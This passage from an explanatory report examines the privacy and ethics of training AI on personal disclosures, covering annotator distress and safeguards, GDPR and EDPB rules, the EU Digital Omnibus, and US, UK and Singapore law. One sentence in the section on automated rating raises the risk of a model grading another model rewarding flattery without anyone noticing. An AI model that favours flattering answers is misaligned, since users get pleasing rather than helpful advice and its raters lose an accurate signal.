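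Researchers have studied crisis-line workers more than annotators, with contradictory results. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors*, a systematic review, reports one study in which 77 percent of volunteers had symptoms of compassion fatigue, a reduced ability to empathize, and another in which only 6 percent had moderate or high emotional exhaustion. The studies measured different things, which may explain much of the gap. In *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, all 110 workers reported low burnout and low secondary traumatic stress, and they were more anxious in the week before a shift than in the week after it. Crisis-line workers may cope better than annotators because they chose to help others and could talk to the caller, but they also carry a responsibility that annotators don't. Work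 by text might be a better comparison, but *Holding the Line* (Sercombe, Devine and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 422 crisis supporters, describes the effects of chat-based support as underexplored.

*Secondary distress in violence researchers* (Grundlingh, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that measured distress in 53 Ugandan researchers before and after they spent five weeks intensively interviewing children, parents and teachers about violence. The researchers' distress didn't rise, but five weeks is short, and most of them were university graduates who could see that the study might help children.

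Reading disclosures probably harms a minority of annotators, most likely those who do it all day, have a history similar to what they read about and can't easily stop. How often they see distressing material depends heavily on the project. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week. At that rate, a contractor who read one chat from each of 50 random users a day would read a chat from such a user about once every 13 working days, and that chat would often be about something else. But a contractor who rated answers to posts from r/SuicideWatch would read about suicide in almost every task, so safeguards that suit Project Lily might be far too weak for that work.

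### Which safeguards help

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limiting annotators' daily exposure, letting them opt out, offering mental health resources and sharing difficult tasks across a team. These suggestions are sensible, but researchers have tested few of them, and mostly on people other than annotators.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring or filtering images | Studies that Savio and colleagues review | Fewer negative feelings, with no loss of efficiency |
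| Cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks | One study that they review | Experienced moderators reported more stress |
| Resilience training | 311 moderators at TaskUs, with no comparison group | Secondary traumatic stress stable, burnout slightly up |
| Group debriefing | Randomized trial with 53 interviewers | No better than watching light-hearted films |
| Counselling | Surveys of moderators | No clear link with lower distress |
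| Talking to colleagues | Survey of moderators | Linked with lower distress |
| Less frequent exposure | Survey of 160 moderators | Linked with lower distress and less secondary trauma |

The debriefing trial has the strongest design of these studies because it assigned interviewers to groups at random. One group met three times to talk about what they had heard and how they had reacted, while the other watched films. The average change in distress was the same in both groups. The trial was small, and it had no group that did neither, so it can't rule out that both activities helped a little. Interviewers who felt well supported by the organization were much less likely to be distressed at the end, but the estimate was very imprecise, and distressed people may judge their employer more harshly.

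Counselling is harder to assess, because people who are struggling are more likely to seek it. Spence and DeMarco found no significant link between using wellbeing services and general distress, although users had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma. About 61 percent of the moderators said the service made them feel valued or heard. Those who worried about its confidentiality were considerably more distressed, so employers should at least make sure counsellors don't report to managers.

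Many contract workers can't get counselling. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist because she lacked health insurance. Other workers avoided counselling because they feared traumatizing the counsellors. Holding sessions during paid time seems to help attendance. When TaskUs held its training during shifts, 80 to 90 percent of employees went.

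Kim and colleagues warned the crowdworkers on *LLUMI* at the start of the task. Such a warning is easy to give and tells people what they are agreeing to, but it may not make the reading easier. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of risk warnings for crowdworkers, cites a 2024 meta-analysis of trigger-warning experiments, which found that the warnings didn't soften people's emotional reactions to the material.

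Warnings are more useful when people can act on them. For *A multi-state evaluation of extreme risk protection orders*, research assistants coded court files about people in crisis whom a judge might bar from having guns. Anyone who felt unable to code a case could hand it back, "no questions asked", and could switch to other work for a while. The team didn't want assistants to have to reveal their own histories to be excused. Project Lily's contractors can choose their tasks, but they see the prompt only after choosing. They would have a real right to refuse only if they could leave a task after reading the prompt without losing money or standing.

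Pay and contracts matter partly because an annotator on piece rates loses income with every task she skips, though nobody has shown that higher pay prevents distress. Researchers hired four part-time workers through a staffing agency to annotate potentially toxic texts for *Directed Social Regard* (2026). They paid $15 an hour for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks, and held group sessions where annotators and researchers worked through difficult examples. A worker with guaranteed hours can take a break without immediately losing pay, and the sessions gave annotators colleagues to talk to.

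A project can also hire people already trained to handle the material. Lorge, Joyce and Kormilitzin (2024), in *Large Language Models Perform on Par with Experts Identifying Mental Health Factors*, had UK psychiatrists label Reddit posts by 12- to 19-year-olds. They warned the psychiatrists about topics such as self-harm and child abuse and paid each £120 for 500 sentences, or about £60 an hour, which implies roughly 14 seconds a sentence. Psychiatrists have probably coped with worse in their clinics, and they know where to get help. But clinicians can be traumatized too, and few developers would pay hundreds of contractors £60 an hour.

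### Conflicts between readers and disclosers

Removing context protects the discloser but makes it harder to judge what would help. Suppose the woman asks ChatGPT whether to call her husband's sister, and a memory summary shows that last month she asked what to do because he had talked about killing himself. The answer that respects his privacy then looks much worse, but a contractor who saw only the redacted question might reward it. Lorge and colleagues withheld usernames from their psychiatrists and gave them selected sentences, marked to show which came from the same post. That was enough context for labelling symptoms, but choosing between two pieces of advice would require more.

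Removing context may not protect annotators either. The team picked sentences by their similarity to mental-health keywords, so the psychiatrists read the painful parts of each post with less of the ordinary life around them. For advice, it might be a better compromise to show whole conversations, with places and dates changed, to a few well-supported annotators on the developer's own systems than to show fragments to hundreds.

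Softening the text creates a similar problem. *HateBuffer* (2025) tries to protect moderators by modifying hate speech before they read it. A moderator may still recognize that a toned-down insult breaks the rules. But if software toned down a message from someone planning suicide, the annotator might prefer an answer that wasn't urgent enough.

Confidentiality agreements can protect the people who wrote the disclosures, but they can also harm annotators. The man who wrote about his uncle has good reason to want annotators not to repeat his story, and a developer can reasonably require them to sign an agreement not to. But an agreement so broad that an annotator is afraid to tell a therapist why she can't sleep could harm her a lot while protecting him very little. It would also rule out talking to colleagues, which is one of the few things that surveys link with lower distress. An agreement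 could instead let annotators discuss their own reactions with anyone, and the material itself with a counsellor or with others on the project.

People who share a discloser's experience may be the best judges of answers, but also the most distressed by reading them. Four workshop participants who examined an annotation scenario for *Queering the Audits* worried that queer annotators would face a concentrated stream of hatred against people like themselves. They also worried that annotators who don't know queer culture would label drag performances or discussions of queer health as harmful. Taking queer annotators off such work would reduce their exposure to hatred but make this mislabeling worse. Survivors of abuse face much the same problem when they annotate posts from a survivors' forum. It seems best to let them volunteer for that work, pay them properly for their knowledge and make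 it easy to stop.

Automated rating would spare annotators and keep strangers from reading the chats. Even in 2024 it did well on simple labels. Lorge and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with a psychiatrist on the specific kind of problem in slightly under half of cases, while psychiatrists agreed with each other in 35 percent. But GPT-4 made serious mistakes, such as recording emotional abuse of a writer who had described someone else's horrific family. Current models are far better and would make fewer such errors.

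Accuracy is one reason to keep people involved. Another is that a model rating another model's answers may reward the flattery that Project Lily is trying to remove, and nobody would notice unless some people also read the chats. Automation can also make the remaining jobs harder, because, as *Locating Risk* observes, human workers increasingly get the complex and sensitive material as routine annotation is automated. A developer that automates the easy 95 percent of ratings may therefore need stronger safeguards for the people who do the rest.

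### What ratings reveal about annotators

Annotators also disclose things about themselves. Someone who repeatedly prefers answers that urge wives to stay with their husbands, or that recommend prayer, reveals something about their beliefs. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what language models memorize, lists among the privacy risks that human labellers could be identified and their preferences leaked. The risk is greatest in a small project with a known team, or in a published dataset that marks which ratings came from the same person.

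Written critiques, which Project Lily's contractors also produce, probably reveal more than rankings do. Hartmann and colleagues warn that models can learn writing styles, which may help someone identify a text's author. An annotator might also mention her own divorce when explaining a rating. Randomizing the stored preferences, as PrivDPO does during training, wouldn't hide any of that.

Refusing tasks can also reveal private information about annotators. If an annotator skips every post about childhood abuse, her employer may infer from the log of skipped tasks something she has never told anyone at work. The employer could avoid this by recording only how many tasks people skip, not which ones.

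## What does the law require?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the woman's post contains personal data about both her and her husband, and a developer must be able to justify using each person's data. The regulation covers companies based in the EU and those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU, including the makers of the main chatbots. The United States has no general equivalent, so the legal requirements there depend on who holds the text, what they promised and which state the discloser lives in.

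A pseudonym doesn't exempt the post from the GDPR. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) as a draft for consultation. Under the draft, information is personal if someone can link it to an identifiable person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The tests by Lermen and colleagues suggest that those means have become cheap, so a developer can no longer assume that nobody would use them.

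### Legitimate interest

The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on one of six legal bases. Consent is one of them, but developers who train on forum posts or chats usually rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB finalized its general guidance on this basis, *Guidelines 1/2024*, in November 2026. Before it starts, a company has to satisfy itself of three things and record its reasons:

1. It is pursuing an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time.
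2. It needs the personal data, because no less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

A developer that wanted to fine-tune a general-purpose assistant on advice posts, including the woman's, would have little trouble showing an interest. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the regulators accept building a conversational agent as an interest, and even developing a model whose final use the company hasn't decided.

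Necessity is harder to show, because Alibaba's researchers got good results without Reddit data. Even a team building a crisis tool would have to explain why invented posts wouldn't be enough. Under the EDPB draft, developers should consider synthetic data before they collect anything, and should leave out websites that by their nature contain data about vulnerable people. Its example is sites used mainly by minors, but a survivors' forum seems to fit the description too.

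The balancing step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. According to Reed Smith, users have no reason to expect AI training on a platform that forbids it and blocks scrapers, but they may have reason to expect it on an open platform that warns them about scraping. This gives legal weight to the norms of the setting, much as contextual integrity would. It also lets a platform change what its users can reasonably expect by adding a sentence to its terms, which few of them read.

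The husband can't have expected anything, because he doesn't know the post exists. That should count in his favour. But a company usually assesses thousands of posts at once, and one person's surprise is unlikely to change the result.

### Health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using special category data, which includes data on health, sex life, sexual orientation and religion, unless a specific exception applies. This exception is required in addition to a legal basis. Information about a person's multiple sclerosis is clearly health data, and courts interpret the term broadly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer had published health data when she wrote on her website that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time.

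One exception covers data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the person must have made a clear and deliberate choice to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. If a woman wrote on an open forum that she had started taking antidepressants, a developer could argue that she had made that choice.

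She could answer that she published a statement by an anonymous stranger, not a fact about herself, and that she used a throwaway account to keep it that way. The developer's argument looks stronger if the developer uses only what she wrote, but it would be much weaker if the developer combined the post with her other accounts. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the court held that his public remark about his sexual orientation didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation that it had obtained elsewhere.

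Even if the exception covers her, it doesn't cover her husband, who published nothing. Nor does it cover a sick parent, a partner who drinks or a child who self-harms when someone else posts about them. It doesn't cover chats either, because typing to a chatbot isn't publishing. A company that trains on health messages from chats needs another exception, such as explicit consent, which users don't give by leaving a default setting unchanged.

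Developers therefore argue that they collect sensitive data only by accident. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", since no search engine can check every page in advance. The EDPB draft suggests that similar reasoning can apply to sensitive data that a scraper picks up incidentally, if the developer takes measures to avoid collecting it and to prevent it from spreading. According to Reed Smith, these measures would include filters before collection, prompt deletion afterwards, and tests of whether anyone can extract the data from the finished model.

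Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that the comparison leaves out the safeguard that made the court's leniency tolerable. A search engine can remove a result at a person's request, and that person can check that it is gone. A developer can filter a model's answers but can't reliably remove one person's data from the model. This is a good objection, and the EDPB could still respond to it, since it isn't expected to adopt a final version before the end of 2026.

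Anyone who wants disclosures for their content also can't argue that they collected them by accident. A company that copies the woman's post while crawling the web has collected her husband's diagnosis incidentally, but a team that builds a dataset from r/SuicideWatch has sought out such disclosures. The law is therefore stricter with the projects most likely to help people in distress than with indiscriminate collection. Academic teams may be able to use a separate exception for scientific research, but it depends on EU or national legislation with its own safeguards and may not cover a company's product.

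### Telling people, and letting them object

A company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned normally has to tell that person. It can skip individual notices if they would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then publish the information and protect people in other ways. The EDPB draft gives an example of each case. A developer that collects a huge set of social media and forum posts going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, can publish a notice on its website instead. A developer that fine-tunes a model on recent discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, must contact each of them.

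A dataset built from a support forum falls somewhere between these. A company that built one as large as the fine-tuning set for *LLUMI* would be using about 14,000 to 42,500 posts. At the rate Reddit allowed when Reagle contacted its users, messaging every poster would take one to three weeks. That effort doesn't sound disproportionate when the posters wrote about suicide, although some would have deleted their accounts and others might find the message upsetting. University researchers would get more leeway, because the exception exists mainly for research, statistics and archives.

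The husband will almost certainly not get a message, because the GDPR doesn't require a company to identify people solely to comply with it. His only notice will be the public one, which, according to Privacy World, no one reads in practice.

With chats, the company collects the data directly from the user and has no such excuse. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), an EU agency had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The agency hadn't told these people that Deloitte would receive their comments. The Court of Justice held that the duty to inform arises when the organization collects the data, and that it depends on whether that organization, not the recipient, can identify people. Constantin applies this to OpenAI's Project Lily and argues that OpenAI had to inform users at the time it collected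 their chats, whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt.

That seems right, but the GDPR lets a company name "categories" of recipients, so a policy that mentions service providers might satisfy the rule on disclosing recipients without telling the woman that a stranger may read about her marriage. Regulators would then have to rely on the broader requirement to be transparent, which is easier for a company to dispute.

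People can also object to a use based on legitimate interest. They have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue. The woman could easily give such reasons. If her objection succeeds, or if the company had no right to use the post, she can have it erased from the dataset. Her husband has the same rights, but he would have to discover the post and give the company enough information to find it.

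### When a model counts as anonymous

Even if the post is erased from a dataset, the woman may have rights over a model already trained on it. The EDPB addressed such models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It rejected the idea that models are always anonymous because they store numbers instead of sentences. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and that ordinary queries could produce such data, whether or not the user was looking for it.

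Regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and the opinion directs them to evidence such as tests for regurgitation and membership inference. The experiments found much more memorization with direct preference methods such as DPO, so a developer who used DPO on a small set of mental-health posts would probably find it harder to show that its model was anonymous than one who used the same posts only to train a reward model. Good average results on these tests wouldn't be enough if a few people's posts were easy to recover.

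The opinion also considers what happens if a developer trained a model on data unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the breach may make later uses unlawful too, and a company that adopts someone else's model should make some effort to check how the developer trained it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation. Regulators could still punish the original breach, but the developer could keep using the model. This part of the law offers little to someone who objects to any use of her story, and not just to the risk of exposure.

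### The Cologne ruling

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied these rules to Meta's plan to train its AI on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. A consumer organization in North Rhine-Westphalia had asked for an urgent injunction, which the court refused days before the training was due to begin.

The court accepted, on the evidence it had, that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. It gave weight to several safeguards. Meta was using only public posts, had told users about its plans, let them object without giving reasons, and said it removed identifiers such as names and email addresses.

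The court's treatment of sensitive data matters most for disclosures. The court reasoned that users who wrote publicly about their own health had made that information public themselves. For third parties, it followed the search engine case and reasoned that the prohibition takes effect only when the person concerned asks the company to remove the data. On that view, Meta could train on a public post about a husband's multiple sclerosis until he asked for its removal. He can't do that if he doesn't know about the post, so the rule protects him least when his wife has hidden it from him.

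The ruling is important, but it came in urgent proceedings, where courts don't investigate the facts fully, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere in Europe. Meta was also training on its own users' posts and could notify them in the app, but a company that scrapes a forum has no account settings to offer the people who wrote there. The ruling doesn't cover private messages to a chatbot.

### The Digital Omnibus

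The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package presented as simplifying the EU's digital laws. *Digital Omnibus Package* (Kaufmann and Eisenmenger, 2026) describes its main proposals on AI. A new Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, and a new exception would allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so the same text might be personal data for one company but not for another.

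In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the new definition in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, then the supervisor, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council, which represents the member states, had similar doubts and dropped the definition from its first compromise text that month. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

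The member states then changed their position on AI twice. In March, Latvia argued that an exception for one technology would undermine a law written to apply to all technologies, in comments published in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). By the middle of the year, the Council had rejected Article 88c, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026). The Council was expected to agree on a position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, as the Czech industry group AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported.

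Ireland took over the chair in July and revived the idea. In its September statement *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the education union federation ETUCE attacked a leaked Irish draft that contained a new Article 88 bis. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify using real data, and Bulgaria and Estonia joined Latvia's objection. On 21 October the Council nevertheless adopted a position that included the article, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

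| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council drafts by mid-2026 | Council position, 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged | Unchanged, but pseudonymized data isn't personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone |
| Legitimate interest for AI | Confirmed in Article 88c | Article 88c dropped | Confirmed in Article 88 bis |
| Right to object to AI training | Unconditional | Dropped with Article 88c | The ordinary right, for which people must give reasons |
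| Sensitive data in training sets | Allowed if the company can't avoid it or remove it with proportionate effort | Only incidental leftovers, with a stricter duty to delete, regular checks and full records | Only incidental leftovers, which the company must delete or, if that's technically impossible, keep out of answers and away from third parties |

People disagree most sharply about what Article 88 bis would do. In *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), the privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, argues that the law would automatically assume that an AI company's interest overrides people's rights, even for people who have never been its customers and for messages they wrote decades ago. noyb adds that the safeguards in Article 88 bis refer to duties companies already have.

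Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, instead reads the same text as still requiring a company to carry out the balancing test. The article allows AI companies to rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), and the test is part of that provision. Kaufmann and Eisenmenger had reached the same conclusion about the Commission's version, which they thought would only help a company show that it had an interest.

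The second reading is more convincing as law. If legislators had wanted to abolish the balancing test for AI, they would hardly have referred companies to the provision that contains it. But noyb may be right about what will happen in practice. If a regulator tried to stop a training run, companies would certainly remind it that legislators had singled out AI training as a legitimate use. noyb is also right that the ordinary right to object adds little for people whose data a company uses on this basis, since they already have that right. The Council's position gives disclosers less on this point than the Commission's did.

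The exception for sensitive data would probably not help someone who builds a dataset from mental-health forums because, as Cornelißen explains, it excludes data a company collects on purpose. The new rule on pseudonymized data might help them more. A company that bought support-forum posts with the usernames removed could argue that they weren't personal data in its hands, in which case it would owe the writers nothing. The argument's success would depend on how regulators judged the company's ability to identify the writers. If an AI agent can identify a writer from a post, the company arguably has that ability, even if it never uses the agent that way.

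Sources disagree about how Germany voted. noyb writes that the position passed with Germany's support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's account is more specific and gives reasons, including that Germany had wanted an assessment of how the new cookie rules would affect businesses. It also fits Ströbele Romero's report that Germany had blocked an earlier vote and proposed exempting some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether. Germany probably did vote against the package, but because it wanted other changes rather than stricter rules for AI. noyb may have been describing Germany's attitude to the AI article.

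None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and it can't negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission until it does. Its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, has ruled out compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. They had more than 1,500 amendments to work through in October.

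People sometimes confuse this proposal with another part of the Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act and has been in force since July 2026. Those amendments mainly postponed deadlines. The Commission's draft also included an Article 4a on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A developer could use a provision like this to check whether a model talks down to people who mention schizophrenia, but not to train a more comforting chatbot. The developer would have to show that synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't work and, as ztfr.eu explains, delete the sensitive data once it had corrected the bias.

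### The United States

HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, applies only to insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and the contractors who handle data for them, though many Americans assume it protects anything they say about their health. It doesn't cover Reddit or the ordinary version of ChatGPT, so it wouldn't apply if the woman described her husband's scans there in detail. If his hospital paid for a chatbot to answer patients' questions, HIPAA would normally cover what he typed into it, but it would no longer protect a copy of his records that he downloaded and connected to a consumer chatbot himself.

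The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap, because it can act against companies that deceive people or treat them unfairly. In 2023 it ordered the online counselling service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million, alleging that the company had promised to keep people's health information private and then shared data about them with Facebook and other advertisers. The FTC can also order a company to delete its models, which gives developers more to fear than a modest fine does. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

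These powers work best when a company has broken a promise. FTC staff warned in February 2024 that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms so that it could train AI on data it had already collected. Anthropic did notify users of its 2025 change, with a pop-up. A company that scrapes the woman's post has promised her nothing, so the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. That would be hard to prove for a post that no model ever repeats. The FTC also has little authority over nonprofits, so it would have struggled to act against Crisis Text Line for breaking its promise of "no commercial use", although it could have investigated Loris.ai.

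Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, goes much further. It covers health information held by companies that HIPAA doesn't reach, including information a company infers. A company must get consent to collect or use this data unless the data is necessary to provide a service the person asked for. Consent has to be a clear, voluntary opt-in, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. People can demand that a company delete their data, and they can sue over violations.

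Applied literally, the Act seems hard to reconcile with training on health-related chats by default. A user in Seattle who asks about her antidepressants has requested an answer but hasn't asked the company to improve future models. Companies could argue that improving the service is part of providing it, but then the consent rule would restrict very little. They could make a better argument that they have de-identified the chats, since the Act doesn't cover data that nobody can reasonably link to a person. That argument depends on how well the de-identification works, and OpenAI concedes that its filter misses some details.

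The Act gives weaker protection to forum posts, because it excludes information that a company reasonably believes a consumer has made available to the general public. It isn't clear whether this exclusion covers a man's diagnosis when his wife posted it.

California has focused on making companies disclose their training data. Since January 2026, state law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of that data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law doesn't require anyone's consent, and the summary need only be high-level, which helps explain why the filings PYMNTS examined are so vague.

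Another California law may help her more. An amendment to the state's consumer privacy act, in effect since 2025, specifies that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. This resembles the EDPB's view of when a model is anonymous, and it could in principle let people have their information deleted from the model itself. But the act, like Washington's, excludes much of what people have made public, so it probably matters more for chats than for forum posts.

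### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, but its regulator has taken a somewhat different approach to AI companies. On 8 October 2026 the Information Commission announced that the largest model developers had agreed to improve how they protect personal data, and it published its expectations for the rest of the industry. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds that these expectations broadly match the EU's guidance but differ on the records developers must keep and how they should treat special category data. A developer serving both markets can't assume that one assessment will satisfy both sets of rules.

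Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act generally requires consent, but it has a broad exception for publicly available data. Unlike the European exception for sensitive data, it applies even if someone other than the person concerned published the data. If the woman's post is on an open forum, the information about her husband's illness is publicly available too. The Act also has no separate prohibition on using health data, although the regulator expects organizations to protect it more carefully.

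The Act also lets a company use personal data it already holds, including chats, to improve its products without consent, if it couldn't reasonably do so with data that doesn't identify people and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate. In March 2024, the regulator confirmed in guidelines that companies can rely on this exception when they develop some kinds of AI system. A court or regulator could object that training on confessions isn't appropriate, but users have no general right to opt out.

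Deleting a post also has less effect in Singapore. The regulator's general guidelines on the Act have long allowed an organization to keep using data that was public when collected, even if it no longer is. The stated reason is that organizations would otherwise have to keep checking whether the data was still public. If the woman took her post down after an hour, a company that had copied it by then could continue to use it.

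## What rules have researchers, forums and developers adopted?

Singapore's regulator would let a company keep using the woman's post after she deletes it, but many academics would remove it from their data. They follow professional rules that are sometimes stricter than the law. Moderators and AI companies have also adopted rules. Most of these rules are voluntary, and few apply to a company that fine-tunes a model for a product.

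### Why US ethics boards let public posts through

American universities have institutional review boards, committees that check research on people before it starts. The federal rules they apply define a human subject as a living person whom a researcher gets information about through direct contact, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record.

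A team that downloads the woman's post has no contact with her, and she put the post where anyone could read it. A board will therefore often decide that the team isn't studying human subjects, so the federal consent requirements don't apply. Even if the board disagrees, a separate exemption covers research on existing, publicly available information. The reasoning is weaker for her husband, because the definition of a human subject covers anyone the information is about, and he talked to his wife in confidence.

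Two studies from autumn 2026 used sensitive posts without being classed as human-subjects research. *r/ADHD* (2026), which analysed posts about managing time, concluded that it fell outside the federal definition because it used public archives, contacted nobody and collected no usernames. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examined posts about teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots. The review process found no human subjects, even though some of the writers may have been minors and some wrote about self-harm and suicide. Both papers added that people still have an interest in privacy when their posts are public, and both studies took precautions that nobody had required.

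Gliniecka observes in *The ethics of publicly available data research* that some researchers start collecting data once a review board grants them an exemption, without considering ethics any further. They may have no coherent guidelines to follow, so this isn't always negligence.

The federal rules bind government-funded research, though nearly all US universities apply them to every study of people, according to *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021). A university can stop a study that breaks them, and the government can withdraw funding. Belgian law requires formal review only for medical experiments, animal studies and research with potential military uses, so a Ghent University team analysed 645,280 Reddit comments without it for *Social Contagion in COVID-19 Discussions within the Belgian Reddit Community* (2025).

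### What researchers do instead of asking

The Ghent team followed the guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an international academic society. Even for public material, the guidelines list questions for researchers to ask at each stage of a project, such as what the writers expected and what could happen if someone traced a quotation. Researchers owe more protection to more vulnerable people. If a team can't ask thousands of people for consent, it can still ask the few it wants to quote.

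AoIR can't punish anyone who ignores this advice. Publishers have more power, because they can reject or retract a paper. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) reproduces the January 2026 rules of the IEEE, a large engineering publisher. Researchers who study human subjects must name the board that oversaw the work or explain why none did, and must report consent or explain its absence. But a team whose board has decided that research on forum posts involves no human subjects can argue that it has nothing to report. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS leaves the same gap, since researchers can answer "N/A" to its question about ethics approval if they used neither crowdworkers nor human subjects.

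Most published studies of Reddit don't mention ethics review. In a 2021 analysis cited by Retraction Watch, only 13.9 percent used a term like "institutional review board". *Remember the Human* (Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 134 papers that did discuss ethics, so it describes the more conscientious part of the field. It found common concerns and precautions, but also gaps that needed more thought.

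Researchers often paraphrase quotations so that nobody can find the original posts with a search engine. This works only if they test the paraphrases, because many reworded quotations still lead back to their sources, as Reagle's *Reddit Research Ethics* points out. The r/ADHD team searched for each of its paraphrases and confirmed that the source didn't come up. However, paraphrasing protects only the few people a paper quotes. A model trained on the same posts gets the original wording unless the team rewrites the whole dataset.

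Researchers also drop deleted posts, but they differ over when to check. The r/ADHD team excluded posts that had disappeared before the archive copied them, and made sure each post it paraphrased was still online when it wrote the paper. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) published only its labels and links to the posts, since Reddit's terms don't allow sharing the text. Anyone who uses the dataset has to download the posts again, and any that their writers have since deleted will be missing. This respects people's decisions better than a fixed copy does, but it makes results harder to reproduce. The gaps would be especially large for advice forums, where people often delete their posts.

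The remaining precaution is to restrict who gets the data. Jagfeld, Lobban and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding who uses Reddit*, collected 21.4 million posts by 19,685 people who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. A university committee approved the study, and the team didn't ask the posters for consent. The team shares the posts only with researchers who sign an agreement on ethical use, and releases details such as age and gender separately to those who can justify needing them. It worried, among other things, that health insurers might train a model on the posts and use it to assess applicants.

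Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, took several of these precautions, but their plan to release the data would undo much of the effect. They analysed about 270,000 posts and comments about AI from education forums, including students' confessions of cheating. An ethics board approved the study, and the team excluded deleted posts, paraphrased sensitive ones in the paper and replaced usernames with codes. However, the team plans to publish the full text of the collection with each post's ID, which anyone could use to find the original post and its username. The team obtained the posts under non-commercial terms but intends to release them under a licence that permits commercial use, so an AI company could fine-tune on the students' confessions without breaking that licence.

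### Datasheets

A datasheet is a list of standard questions that a dataset's builders answer about how they made it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018. The questions cover whether anyone notified the people in the data, whether those people consented, and whether they can withdraw their consent.

Dolma, a large open collection of pretraining text that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2023, includes many years of Reddit posts. Its builders explain that they often can't tell who wrote a text, and that trying to find out could intrude on people who chose to be anonymous. They didn't get individual consent, but people can ask them to remove text by or about them. The builders of DataComp-LM, a larger open collection from 2024, say they didn't notify individuals. Their text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web whose crawler skips sites that opt out.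 This lets a website's owner, but not the people who post there, keep its pages out of future crawls.

Dolma's approach is better for people who have disclosed personal information. In principle, even the woman's husband could use it if he knew about the post, but it has the same limits as any other deletion.

Nobody has to publish a datasheet unless a conference or employer asks for one, and there is normally no penalty for answering that nobody consented. The ethics checklist that Yüce and colleagues completed has a question on whether they discussed how they obtained consent. They answered "Yes" and explained that they hadn't sought any, which is a correct answer because the question is about disclosure. Good documentation helps other developers decide whether to use a dataset, but it doesn't replace asking the writers for consent.

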